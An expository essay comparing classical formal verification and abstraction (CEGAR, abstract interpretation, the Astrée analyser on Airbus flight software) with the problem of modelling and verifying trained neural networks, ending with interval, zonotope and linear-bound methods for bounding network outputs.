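# Formal models of machine-learning components, compared with classical system abstraction

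## How classical verification shrinks a system it already knows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to processors, device drivers and flight-control software, where a rare fault can be costly or fatal and tests can only sample the possible runs. The proof is about a model, a mathematical description that a tool called a verifier can analyse, so it is only as reliable as the correspondence between the model and the concrete system, meaning the actual program or circuit. Engineers traditionally build the model by omitting detail from a complete written design. Many systems now also contain components trained from data, such as the neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. How far the traditional method extends to such components is an open question that depends on what the method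 requires.

### The verifier's inputs and answers

A verifier takes a system S, an environment E and a property Φ. S describes the program or circuit. E describes what the surroundings may do to it, such as which sensor readings can arrive. Φ is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier looks for an execution of S, under conditions allowed by E, that violates Φ. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step trace that an engineer can replay. If it proves that none exists, it reports that S satisfies Φ in E, and some tools attach a proof that an independent checker can inspect.

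A small example program has one unsigned 32-bit counter, x, which starts at 0. On each turn, x grows by 4 and the program outputs y = x/2. Φ is the property that y is always even. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad, here an odd output, never happens. The program reads no input, so E is empty. If the step size came from a sensor, E would have to list the possible steps, and whether Φ holds would depend on that list. Φ would still hold with steps of 4 and 8, but a first step of 2 would take x to 2 and y to 1.

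The property is true because half of a multiple of 4 is a multiple of 2. A verifier could also establish it by brute force. A 32-bit variable has 4,294,967,296 possible values, the counter takes a quarter of them before it overflows to 0, and a modern computer can check those in seconds. But a second, independent 32-bit variable raises the number of combinations to about 1.8 × 10^19, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly six centuries. A program's state is a full snapshot of its memory at one point in its execution, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable, which engineers call the state explosion problem.

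Rice's theorem implies that no fully automatic tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program behaves as required. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) describe what a tool's designer can give up in response: full automation, by asking a person for help; generality, by accepting only some programs; or completeness, by sometimes rejecting a correct program. They hold that every formal method must still be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the concrete system violates it.

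### Why a proof about the small model holds of the large system

An abstraction is a simpler model with a stated relation to the concrete system that lets conclusions about one apply to the other. The relation is usually a map, h, from concrete states to abstract states. Many concrete states map to the same abstract state, so the verifier works with a smaller set of states.

In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) build the abstract model from h by two rules. An abstract state is a starting state if at least one concrete starting state maps to it. An abstract step leads from A to B if at least one concrete step leads from a state in A to a state in B. Because one concrete case is enough under either rule, the abstract model allows every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly more. Such a model is called an over-approximation.

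A safety proof for the abstract model carries over to the concrete system. Suppose the concrete system had an execution s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ended in a forbidden state. Then h(s₀) is an abstract starting state and each pair h(sᵢ), h(sᵢ₊₁) is an abstract step, so h(s₀), …, h(sₙ) is an execution of the abstract model that ends in an abstract state containing a forbidden concrete state. If the verifier has shown that the abstract model never reaches such a state, the concrete execution cannot exist. Clarke and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which covers any specification in a logic that quantifies over all executions, provided that concrete states with the same abstract state agree on the elementary formulas in the specification. The restriction to all executions is needed because an abstract execution that reaches a desired state may be one that merging states added, so its existence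 is no evidence about the concrete system.

For the same reason, a violation in the abstract model does not by itself prove that the concrete system has a fault. The violation may correspond to a real fault, or it may pass through a state or step that the concrete system never exhibits. In the second case, it is a spurious counterexample, and the tool's report is a false alarm.

In the counter example, let h keep only the parity of x, so that 4.3 billion values become two abstract states, "even" and "odd". Since x starts at 0 and grows by 4, the abstract model never leaves "even". But "even" contains both 0, 4 and 8, for which y is even, and 2, 6 and 10, for which y is odd and therefore forbidden. A sound analysis must treat an abstract state as forbidden if any of its members is, so it reports a violation. The alarm is false because x is always a multiple of 4 and never reaches 2, 6 or 10.

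Now let h map x to its remainder after division by 4, which gives four abstract states. The counter starts with remainder 0, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder, even at the overflow, because 2^32 is a multiple of 4. Every x with remainder 0 gives an even y, so reasoning about four abstract states proves the property for all 4.3 billion values of x.

Both maps are sound, but they differ in precision, which measures how few impossible behaviours an over-approximation adds. Precision also depends on the question. The four remainder classes contain no information about size, so they cannot show that x reaches 100 after 25 turns. In the abstract model, the counter goes from "remainder 0" to "remainder 0", which could equally stand for a jump from 0 to 4,000.

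Merging states can mislead even when the property cleanly separates the merged classes. In an example from Clarke and colleagues' paper, a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the specification requires that it always turns red again. If h merges green and yellow into a single state "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The abstract light can repeat that step forever and never return to red, although the real light always returns to red.

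### Finding a good map

In 2000, Clarke and colleagues described abstraction as typically a manual process that often required considerable creativity. Manual abstraction is also risky. Model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a finite model, gives a definite yes or no about the model, but Urban and Miné point out that when a user has simplified the system by hand, the answer holds only for the simplified version. If an engineer leaves out a detail that matters, the proof may be valid for the model but not apply to the real system. Most later work has therefore gone into deriving the abstraction map mechanically from the program or circuit.

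Predicate abstraction groups a program's concrete states using a list of yes-or-no statements about its variables. Two concrete states share an abstract state exactly when every statement has the same truth value in both, so n statements give at most 2^n abstract states. For the counter, the statement "x is even" gives the parity map. Adding "x is divisible by 4" gives only three classes, since no odd number is divisible by 4. These three classes are enough for the proof.

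The program text is a natural place to look for the statements. Clarke and colleagues collect the conditions on which a design branches and merge all values that give the same result on every condition. They relate this method to earlier work on predicates by Graf and Saïdi. In one of their examples, two variables, a and b, each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the design tests only whether a = b, whether a < b and whether b = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five classes.

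A first map of this kind is often too coarse. The contribution for which the paper is known is a loop that repairs it, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which refinement means making an abstraction more detailed, usually to remove a spurious counterexample. The loop has these steps:

1. Build an initial abstraction from the design.
2. Check the abstract model. If the property holds there, stop with a proof. If it fails, test whether the abstract counterexample matches a concrete execution, and if it does, stop and report the fault.
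3. If it matches none, split the abstract state at which the match breaks down, and return to step 2.

For the counter, the loop could start by tracking only parity, which raises an alarm at "even". The only concrete starting state in that class is 0, which doesn't violate the property (the violating values are 2, 6, 10 and so on), so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then splits "even" into multiples of 4 and the other even numbers, leaves "odd" unchanged, and finds the proof on the second pass.

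A state can usually be split in many ways. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so they use a fast rule that gives a good split but not always the best one. Their hardest test was a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, each storing one bit, which gives around 2^500 conceivable states. The two model checkers they tried first could not handle it. The new method automatically abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error in the design. For finite systems and the most common forms of counterexample, the loop always ends in a proof or a real fault. This guarantee does not extend to software. Urban and Miné report that Microsoft has used the technique successfully on Windows device drivers, but that in certain cases the refinement never terminates.

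*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) introduced the technique of the same name, which is both a general theory of approximating what programs do and a method for building program analysers. Such an analyser executes the program's instructions on descriptions of sets of values rather than on single values. The set of allowed descriptions is called an abstract domain. The simplest numerical domain uses intervals. If x lies between 0 and 10, the analyser can conclude that x + 4 lies between 4 and 14 without listing the values in between.

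The loop counter x lies in [0, 0] before the first iteration, in [0, 4] after at most one, and in [0, 8] after at most two, so the analysis would need about a billion rounds before the interval stopped growing. An operation called widening speeds this up by immediately replacing an unstable bound with a much larger value, here the largest 32-bit number. The analysis then ends quickly, but it finds only that x lies between 0 and 4,294,967,295. Intervals cannot express that x is even, so the analyser raises a false alarm.

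Among other domains, *octagons* bound sums and differences of two variables, and *polyhedra* express any linear inequality but require much more computation. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) lists them beside the domain of linear congruences, which records remainders and is the one needed for the counter. A congruence analysis starts from x = 0, gets x = 4 after one iteration, and takes the tightest description that covers both, "x is a multiple of 4". Another iteration leaves the description unchanged, so the analysis has found the modulus without being given it.

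| What the abstraction keeps of x | Values of x that it allows | Result for "y is always even" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no abstraction) | 1,073,741,824 | Proved, by enumeration |
| Smallest and largest value | 4,294,967,296 | False alarm |
| Parity (two classes) | 2,147,483,648 | False alarm |
| Remainder modulo 4 (four classes) | 1,073,741,824 | Proved |

A user of abstract interpretation has to accept the concrete semantics and trust that the pen-and-paper proofs are correct and the analyser is free of bugs, but nothing more. As Urban and Miné explain, the concrete semantics is a mathematical account of what each instruction of the language does, and the method derives every later approximation from it in a way that preserves soundness.

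### Astrée and the conditions for its success

Urban and Miné use avionics as their example of formal methods in full industrial use, and the analyser they discuss most often is Astrée. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing it in November 2001. It is designed to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, out-of-bounds array access or arithmetic overflow. Urban and Miné report that it combines more than 40 abstract domains and analyses whole programs of up to a few million lines with very few false alarms. DO-178C, the current revision of the standard for certifying aircraft software, accepts such proofs as evidence and requires soundness.

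According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 the Astrée analyzer automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software contains no run-time errors. The program has 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC.

In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) describe how they developed Astrée through a long series of refinements by hand. They began with an earlier analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on a program with about 10,000 global and static variables. They chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could attribute nearly every alarm to the analyser's imprecision. They traced sample alarms to their causes, added or sharpened an abstract domain, and ran the analysis again, until 11 alarms remained, or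 3 in some versions of the program. They considered predicate abstraction but decided against it. Astrée's analysis of the program's main loop produced some 82,000 assertions containing over 16,000 numerical constants, of which at most 550 appear in the program text. With predicate abstraction, someone would have had to supply the other constants in advance.

Engineers at Airbus later repeated the exercise without the tool's designers. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, at roughly six hours per run. The first run gave 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings reduced them to 327. Many of these came from one interpolation function, which divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries of a table. Neighbouring entries always differ, but the analyser had merged all table positions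 into one description, in which the difference could be zero. Souyris and Delmas inserted an instruction to treat each position separately, and the total fell to 11. This is the same kind of repair as the one made to the counter's parity map, applied to industrial code. They eventually removed every false alarm. One of the last alarms was genuine. The code stored a constant too large for its variable, and the C standard leaves the result to the particular compiler.

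Several features of these programs made the result possible, and they can be grouped under S, E and Φ. S was C source code, and an international standard defines what C instructions mean, so the analyser could start from a concrete semantics. The programs used only a restricted part of C, without dynamic memory allocation or recursion. Most of the code was generated from control engineers' block diagrams, so it consisted of calls to small library components with short, local loops.

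Relating all 10,000 variables to one another would have taken too much computation, so Blanchet and colleagues had the tool relate only those that occur together in a linear assignment or test within one block of code. On the large program this gave 2,600 groups of about four variables each, 400 of which improved the result. A tool can choose such groups only because the programmers, or their code generator, put related quantities near each other under names that stay the same from line to line.

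E contained only value ranges for a few hardware inputs and an upper limit on running time. Φ was also already in writing, since the language standard and the source code are enough to define the absence of run-time errors. Blanchet and colleagues had no access to the code's high-level specification, but they did not need it for this property. However, Souyris and Delmas state that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. For example, a flight controller that computes the wrong rudder angle without causing a run-time error would pass.

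A proof about the C source does not automatically hold for the machine code that runs on the aircraft. Urban and Miné describe how a second tool, the CompCert compiler, closes this gap. CompCert's developers proved mathematically that its output behaves as the source does, provided that the source contains no undefined operations, and Astrée establishes that it contains none. Together, the two results show that the property also holds for the machine code, with an explicit relation at each step.

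### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a function made of arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. According to Urban and Miné, the most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −5 and constant 0 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 6 − 5 = 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, the sum is 2 − 5 = −3, which ReLU replaces with 0.

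A layer computes its outputs x′ from its inputs x by the rule x′ = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b lists the constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The last layer usually omits the maximum and produces the result, such as one score for "pedestrian" and another for "no pedestrian".

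Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights. *ML + FV = ♡?* (Amrani, Lúcio and Bibal, 2018) characterises machine learning in general as the optimisation of an objective function on training data. Usually the data are examples with known answers, and the objective measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. A training program starts with arbitrary weights. It computes the outputs for some of the examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. When the engineers stop training, the weights no longer change, and the result is a frozen network, which is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. It is defined as exactly as the counter program, but no engineer wrote the numbers in it, and the values in its inner layers have no names to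 show what they represent.

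## The argument that learned components pose a different modelling problem

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that components based on machine learning need new abstraction techniques, although an engineer might expect to abstract a frozen network in the same way as a circuit or a C program, since it too has a complete written description. Their goal, which they call Verified AI, is to build AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. They see five obstacles: modelling the environment E, writing the specification Φ, modelling a system S that learns, building proof engines that are fast enough, and designing systems that are correct from the start. The argument about abstraction concerns S, but E and Φ also matter to it.

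### How the argument changed between 2016 and 2022

The three authors published their first version in July 2016, in response to a call for white papers for a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for AI. They revised it in October 2017, July 2020 and 2022.

In the 2017 version, they write that in most traditional applications of formal verification S is "precisely known", because it is a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language. The modeller's main task is then to reduce its size by leaving out irrelevant details. They argue that a system that learns is different because it evolves as it encounters new data and situations. They add that a deep neural network is hard to model even after training has stopped, citing its millions of training examples, non-linear parts, stochastic behaviour and thousands of parameters. These are weak reasons for a new kind of abstraction,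 because the number of training examples stops mattering once the weights are fixed, many networks involve no randomness when they run, and ordinary programs also contain non-linear operations.

The July 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) keeps the phrase "precisely known" but lists the difficulties more carefully: the size of the input, the number of parameters, changes after deployment, and a specification that depends on the surrounding system. The running example is an automated emergency braking system for a car. A camera takes images, a network detects and classifies the objects in them, and a controller brakes when the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle require it.

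The 2022 text kept the four difficulties but replaced "precisely known" with "fixed and known at design time". A network whose weights stop changing before deployment also fits this new description of a traditional system, because it is fixed at design time and its owner has all the weights. Only a component that continues to learn clearly falls outside the description. For a frozen network, the case for new techniques must therefore depend on the other three difficulties.

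### Size, change and context

The 2022 version sets each camera image in the braking example at 1000 × 600 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. Each image takes up 14.4 million bits, whereas the Fujitsu circuit that Clarke and colleagues checked had about 500 one-bit latches. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that formal methods have already handled high-dimensional inputs in digital circuits, but says that inputs to perception components differ because they mix discrete and continuous variables.

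A learned component's size alone is weak evidence that it poses a new modelling problem. The remainder map from the counter example needs four abstract states whether the counter has 32 bits or 64. The difficulty depends on whether there is a small map that can be used to decide whether the property holds, and whether anyone can find it.

The networks that the authors used for the braking system had up to 60 million parameters (weights and constants) in tens of layers, and the authors conclude that the verifier faces a huge search space. Networks have since grown much larger, and a comparison with a network of one trillion parameters, nearly 17,000 times as many, shows which verification methods remain practical. At a billion steps per second, a method that needs one step per parameter takes 0.06 seconds on the smaller network and about 17 minutes on the larger. A method that needs one step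 for every pair of parameters takes three weeks on the smaller network and about 16 million years on the larger.

However, the parameters of a frozen network are constants, like the number 4 in the counter program, so they do not multiply the number of states as extra variables do. The search space comes from the inputs and from whether each neuron replaces its sum with 0. Parameters become variables only if the component keeps learning after deployment. The paper's example is a robot that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards its actions bring. For such a component, the verifier must either allow for every future change at design time or repeat the verification as the component changes.

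Dependence on context is a different sort of difficulty because it affects what counts as an error. If the detector misses a pedestrian 200 metres away while the car is moving at walking pace, the miss has no consequences. The same mistake at ten metres and higher speed could kill someone. A model of the network alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the paper calls for techniques that model a learned component together with its surroundings.

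### The premises

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. To verify a system, one needs a model of it in a form that a verifier can analyse efficiently.
2. In most traditional applications, engineers know the system before they start to model it, so their main task is to leave out irrelevant details.
3. A learned component has a very large input space and very many parameters, may change after deployment, and often has a specification only as part of a larger system.
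4. For a component with these features, existing techniques do not produce a model that is both small enough to analyse and close enough to the component to prove useful properties.
5. Therefore, the verification of systems with learned components requires new abstraction techniques.

The fourth premise is not in the texts, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A component could have every feature in premise 3 and still be handled by a technique from the 1970s. The claim cannot be that no old technique is useful, since the 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* lists the use of abstract interpretation on neural networks among the promising advances. The dispute is therefore about how much of the classical method still works for neural networks, which depends on what engineers are assumed to know in premise 2.

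### Three senses of "known"

An engineer may know a system's text, its behaviour, or which of its details matter to a given property. A small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use as a running example is enough to tell these apart. It has two inputs, four ReLU neurons in two layers, and two outputs:

- z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂)
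- z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃
- y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

These six lines are the network's complete text, and a frozen network of any size has a text of this kind. Companies may keep the weights secret, as they do with source code. Kwiatkowska and Zhang still hold that networks, being "fully data-driven", differ significantly from the state-transition models of conventional software. Their contrast is about where a network comes from and what form it takes, not about anything missing from its text.

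Knowing the behaviour means being able to work out what the system does with each input. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the lines above give z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. With exact arithmetic, the text determines the output for every input. On real computers it may not, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

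Verifiers usually receive networks in the ONNX file format, which does not record the order of operations. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Parallel hardware introduces further variation, and some software chooses among several algorithms for the same layer at run time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who invalidated verifiers' proofs about real numbers by finding floating-point counterexamples to the proved properties.

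So a frozen network is defined as exactly as a program mathematically, but that claim needs qualifying when the network runs on hardware. This gap doesn't look permanent. C also leaves some results to the compiler, as Souyris and Delmas found at Airbus, but it has a standard that analyser designers can start from. An ONNX working group has begun to write a profile of the format for safety-related systems, which may eventually provide a similar starting point for networks.

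Knowing which details matter is harder. For example, an engineer may want to prove that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ for every input. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least 0, which makes y₁ at least 0 and y₂ at most 0. This proof uses only the last two lines and the fact that z₃ and z₄ are ReLU outputs, so the engineer could delete all the weights in the first four lines and still prove the property.

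The property that y₁ is at most 4 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1 is also true, but a proof has to relate the two neurons of the first layer, so it depends on that layer's weights and the relation between them. z₁ reaches its maximum of 2 only when both inputs are 1, and z₂ is then 0. An interval analysis bounds z₁ and z₂ separately, which gives an upper bound of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for y₁ and raises a false alarm.

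A person can see this in six lines, but nobody can see it among thousands of neurons, and the text of a network is less helpful than the text of a program. Clarke and colleagues built their first abstraction from the conditions on which a design branches. A network has such conditions too, since every ReLU neuron tests whether its sum is positive. The four tests in the example have 16 conceivable combinations of results, of which only 5 can occur, while a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons has 2^1000 conceivable combinations. In a fully connected layer, each test also involves every neuron in the previous layer, so nothing in the text marks one test as more important than another. A network also lacks the names and the grouping into blocks that Astrée's designers relied on.

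The argument depends on this last sense of "known". In the other two senses, premise 2 describes a frozen network as well as it describes a C program, because the network's text is available and its behaviour is nearly determined. Even in the last sense, the contrast is one of degree. Astrée's designers had the full source code and still needed a long series of manual refinements. People choose the parts of a classical program for a purpose, which leaves clues about which details matter, though not a complete answer. Training leaves few clues of that kind.

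### A frozen network is already a program

A critic could answer that a frozen network is an unusually simple program. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) classes networks as differentiable programs, meaning programs whose output has a computable rate of change with respect to their numbers. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from input to output, so there are no loops. An analyser therefore needs no widening and never has to search for a description that an iteration leaves unchanged. The network also has no pointers or dynamic memory, two features of C that the aircraft programs had to restrict or avoid.

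Theoretical results also seem to support the critic. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that decides correctness for every program. For feed-forward ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, however, Urban and Miné describe the problem as NP-complete. It is hard in the worst case, but some algorithms always reach the right answer given enough time, ignoring rounding errors. The classical refinement loop can also be used on neural networks. In the first formal verification method for these networks, Pulina and Tacchella approximated each neuron's curved activation function over a set of intervals, and made the intervals finer when a counterexample was spurious. Recurrent networks contain cycles, but an engineer can unfold them for a fixed number of time steps.

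This work shows that sound abstraction of networks is possible, but it may require too much computation to be practical. In Pulina and Tacchella's case study, which used a network with three hidden neurons, a tenfold gain in precision made the verifier's input a hundred times as large. Later methods for bounding a network's outputs do far better, but a complete method may still have to treat positive and negative input sums as separate cases for every ReLU neuron, doubling the number of cases with each neuron.

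The absence of loops is also less of an advantage than it seems. In the counter program, the analyser proves one fact about the single loop body and reuses it for every iteration. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weights, so there is little to reuse.

The code that runs a network contains loops and calls large libraries for matrix arithmetic. If all of that code were available, an ordinary software verifier could in principle check it, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural network code. Automated testing currently works better on such code, although it cannot prove correctness.

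The objection refutes premise 4 if the premise means that classical abstraction does not apply to networks. It is compatible with the narrower claim that the maps and abstract domains that succeed on C programs are often the wrong ones for networks. That claim is about performance, so only results from running tools can settle it.

### Engineers have modelled unknown parts before

Verification has never required complete knowledge of a system. Programs call closed-source libraries, and chips contain analogue circuits whose behaviour varies with temperature and manufacturing. Engineers make assumptions about such parts, for example that a library function may return anything its documentation permits, or that a voltage stays within a stated range. The Airbus proofs depended on such ranges for a few hardware inputs.

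Seshia and colleagues describe the same practice for environments. In successful work on device drivers, the verifier did not need to know the environment and could treat it as a non-deterministic process that may do anything a list of constraints allows. Urban and Miné add that when a system is too large for model checking, the user has to supply a simplified model by hand. Established algorithms can also learn a model of an unknown system by sending it queries. On this view, a trained component is another opaque system, and "precisely known" was always an idealisation.

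The practice works only if the constraints are tight enough to support a proof. If the model of the braking system allows the pedestrian detector to return any answer, the detector may always report an empty road, in which case the car never brakes and the verifier finds a collision. This analysis is sound but worthless, because it would reject every braking system that relies on a detector. Seshia and colleagues expect the same problem with city traffic, where a non-deterministic model is likely to produce too many spurious bug reports.

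To rule out the empty-road case, an engineer needs a constraint such as "the detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres in daylight", and a reason to believe it. For a closed-source library, the engineer can rely on documentation by people who know what the code is meant to do. For an analogue circuit, physical laws limit how far the output can move between two measured points. A trained network usually has neither documentation nor physical laws of this kind to support the constraint. According to Urban and Miné, it comes with only probabilistic guarantees, which are tied to the training data.

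Measuring a learned component's behaviour on some inputs also provides little information about its behaviour on the inputs between them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard camera image of a red traffic light, in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify the light as green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but it shows that a correct output for one image does not guarantee a correct output for another that looks the same to a driver.

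The critic is right that opaque parts are not new, and the paper's wording, "most traditional applications", allows for them. But a learned component lacks an independent source of constraints, so someone has to extract them from the weights, infer them from observed behaviour, or derive them from the needs of the whole system.

### The missing specification

Another reply is that the difficulty lies in the specification Φ rather than in the system model S. Even with a perfect and conveniently small model of the pedestrian detector, the verifier could not begin, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* itself calls such a definition extremely difficult, if not impossible, and notes that labelled data is often the only specification there is. In 2022, its authors added that the problem arises for any implementation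 of the perception module. If that is right, learning is not the cause, because a detector written entirely by hand would face the same problem.

Astrée could avoid the question of which property to check because the C standard supplies one, the absence of run-time errors. A ReLU network has almost no possible run-time errors apart from numerical overflow, and proving their absence would not show that the network recognises pedestrians correctly.

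It is also unclear which inputs a specification should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues hold that it should cover only the inputs that the network will actually meet in operation, which form a small part of all possible pixel arrays, but in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of that part. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. Within such a region, one can require robustness, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For a network f and an example x̂, the requirement is

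for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. This formula needs no definition of a pedestrian. It also does not require the output for x̂ to be correct, and a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it perfectly.

ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a good specification, so it allows the two difficulties to be separated. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the relative angles, and output one of five advisories. Its designers formulated nine properties, one of which is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

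Here both the text of the networks and the specification Φ were available, but verification was still slow. Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, a verifier built for ReLU networks, needed several hours, and in one case more than two days. Its successor, Marabou, verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks within one hour each. A good specification therefore does not remove the modelling problem, but with five meaningful inputs instead of 1.8 million colour values, better tools soon made it manageable.

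For perception, the two difficulties are hard to separate, because a detail is irrelevant only in relation to some property. The counter's parity, for example, is sufficient for checking one property but useless for another. Until someone can state what the detector must do, nobody can determine which of its 60 million parameters an abstraction may ignore, so an incomplete Φ also leaves the model of S incomplete.

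Cordeiro and colleagues show that a proof about a whole program containing a network needs three parts. The first part shows that the network has some property stated in terms of lists of numbers. The second shows that any network with that property solves the real task acceptably once its inputs and outputs are translated into meaningful quantities. The third shows that the program is correct when it uses any acceptable solution to that task.

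The translation itself can create false alarms. If a yes-or-no input is stored as 0 or 1, each input that the verifier must restrict to exact values sharply increases the computation required, so engineers commonly allow any value between 0 and 1. A counterexample may then depend on an input of 0.97, which means neither yes nor no. This is a spurious counterexample, as in classical abstraction, except that the over-approximation affects the inputs rather than the program.

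The paper that raises the specification problem also proposes an answer, which is to start from the whole system. Requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from every object is much easier than defining a pedestrian, and constraints on the detector can be derived from that requirement. This approach accepts a good part of the objection, and it requires the model to include the controller, the car and the road.

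### The proposed remedies

In 2017, Seshia and colleagues proposed automated abstraction, which turns a learned component into a simpler model without manual work. They also proposed that components supply explanations with their predictions. By 2020 they had added semantic feature spaces, which describe a scene by a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and time of day, rather than by its pixels. All three are ways of finding out which details matter, the first from the network's weights, the second from the reasons for a particular output, and the third from the scene in front of the camera.

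## Bounding what a frozen network can compute

A verifier can calculate limits on a frozen network's outputs for a whole region of inputs at once, using only its weights. It starts from a description of the region, such as all images whose colour values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. It then computes, layer by layer, a description of the values that the neurons can take. Where an exact description would be too complicated, the verifier uses a simpler one that includes every possible value and some impossible ones. If no output in the final description violates the specification, then no input in the region can produce a violation.

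This is abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, with layers in place of program instructions. Gehr and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2018 with a tool called AI2. How much such a tool can prove depends largely on the kind of description it uses.

### Intervals

The simplest description gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit. To find the largest weighted sum a neuron can receive, the verifier takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The smallest sum uses the opposite limits. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier can apply it to the two limits, and a sum between −3 and 2 becomes an output between 0 and 2.

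Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how neurons vary together, which can cause false alarms. For example, a network with one input and two hidden neurons computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. At least one neuron always outputs 0, and y is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and meets a specification that it be at most 1.5. But x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so the interval for each neuron's output is [0, 1] and the interval for y is [0, 2]. The verifier raises an alarm because 2 exceeds 1.5, even though y could equal 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second.

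Splitting the input range at 0 removes the alarm. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x in [0, 1], the neurons swap roles and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the property. This is the same kind of refinement as in the counter program, where the verifier split "even" into two classes. Splitting works well for networks such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five inputs. For an image with 1.8 million colour values, halving every range once would produce 2^1,800,000 regions.

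### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope describes a set of possible neuron values and keeps some of the relations between neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies a verifier called CORA to language models, defines a zonotope as the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. When one entry of β changes, all the neurons that depend on it change together, in the same or opposite directions. A weighted sum maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For ReLU, the verifier approximates the function with a straight line and adds a new entry to β to cover the largest error.

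In the example, each neuron's sum z lies in [−1, 1], and on that range ReLU(z) is never more than 1/4 away from the line z/2 + 1/4. The verifier therefore writes

- ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + β₂/4
- ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + β₃/4

Adding the two cancels x/2 and −x/2, which leaves y = 1/2 + β₂/4 + β₃/4. This lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope proves the property without a split. However, at x = −1 the zonotope allows ReLU(x) to be as low as −1/2, which an interval would exclude.

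Linear bounds, on which the tools CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) rely, give each neuron one linear expression as a floor and another as a ceiling. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. On [−1, 1] the ceiling is (z + 1)/2. The two neurons of the example are then at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such expressions backwards through the layers until the limit on the output is a linear expression in the inputs, whose maximum is easy to find.

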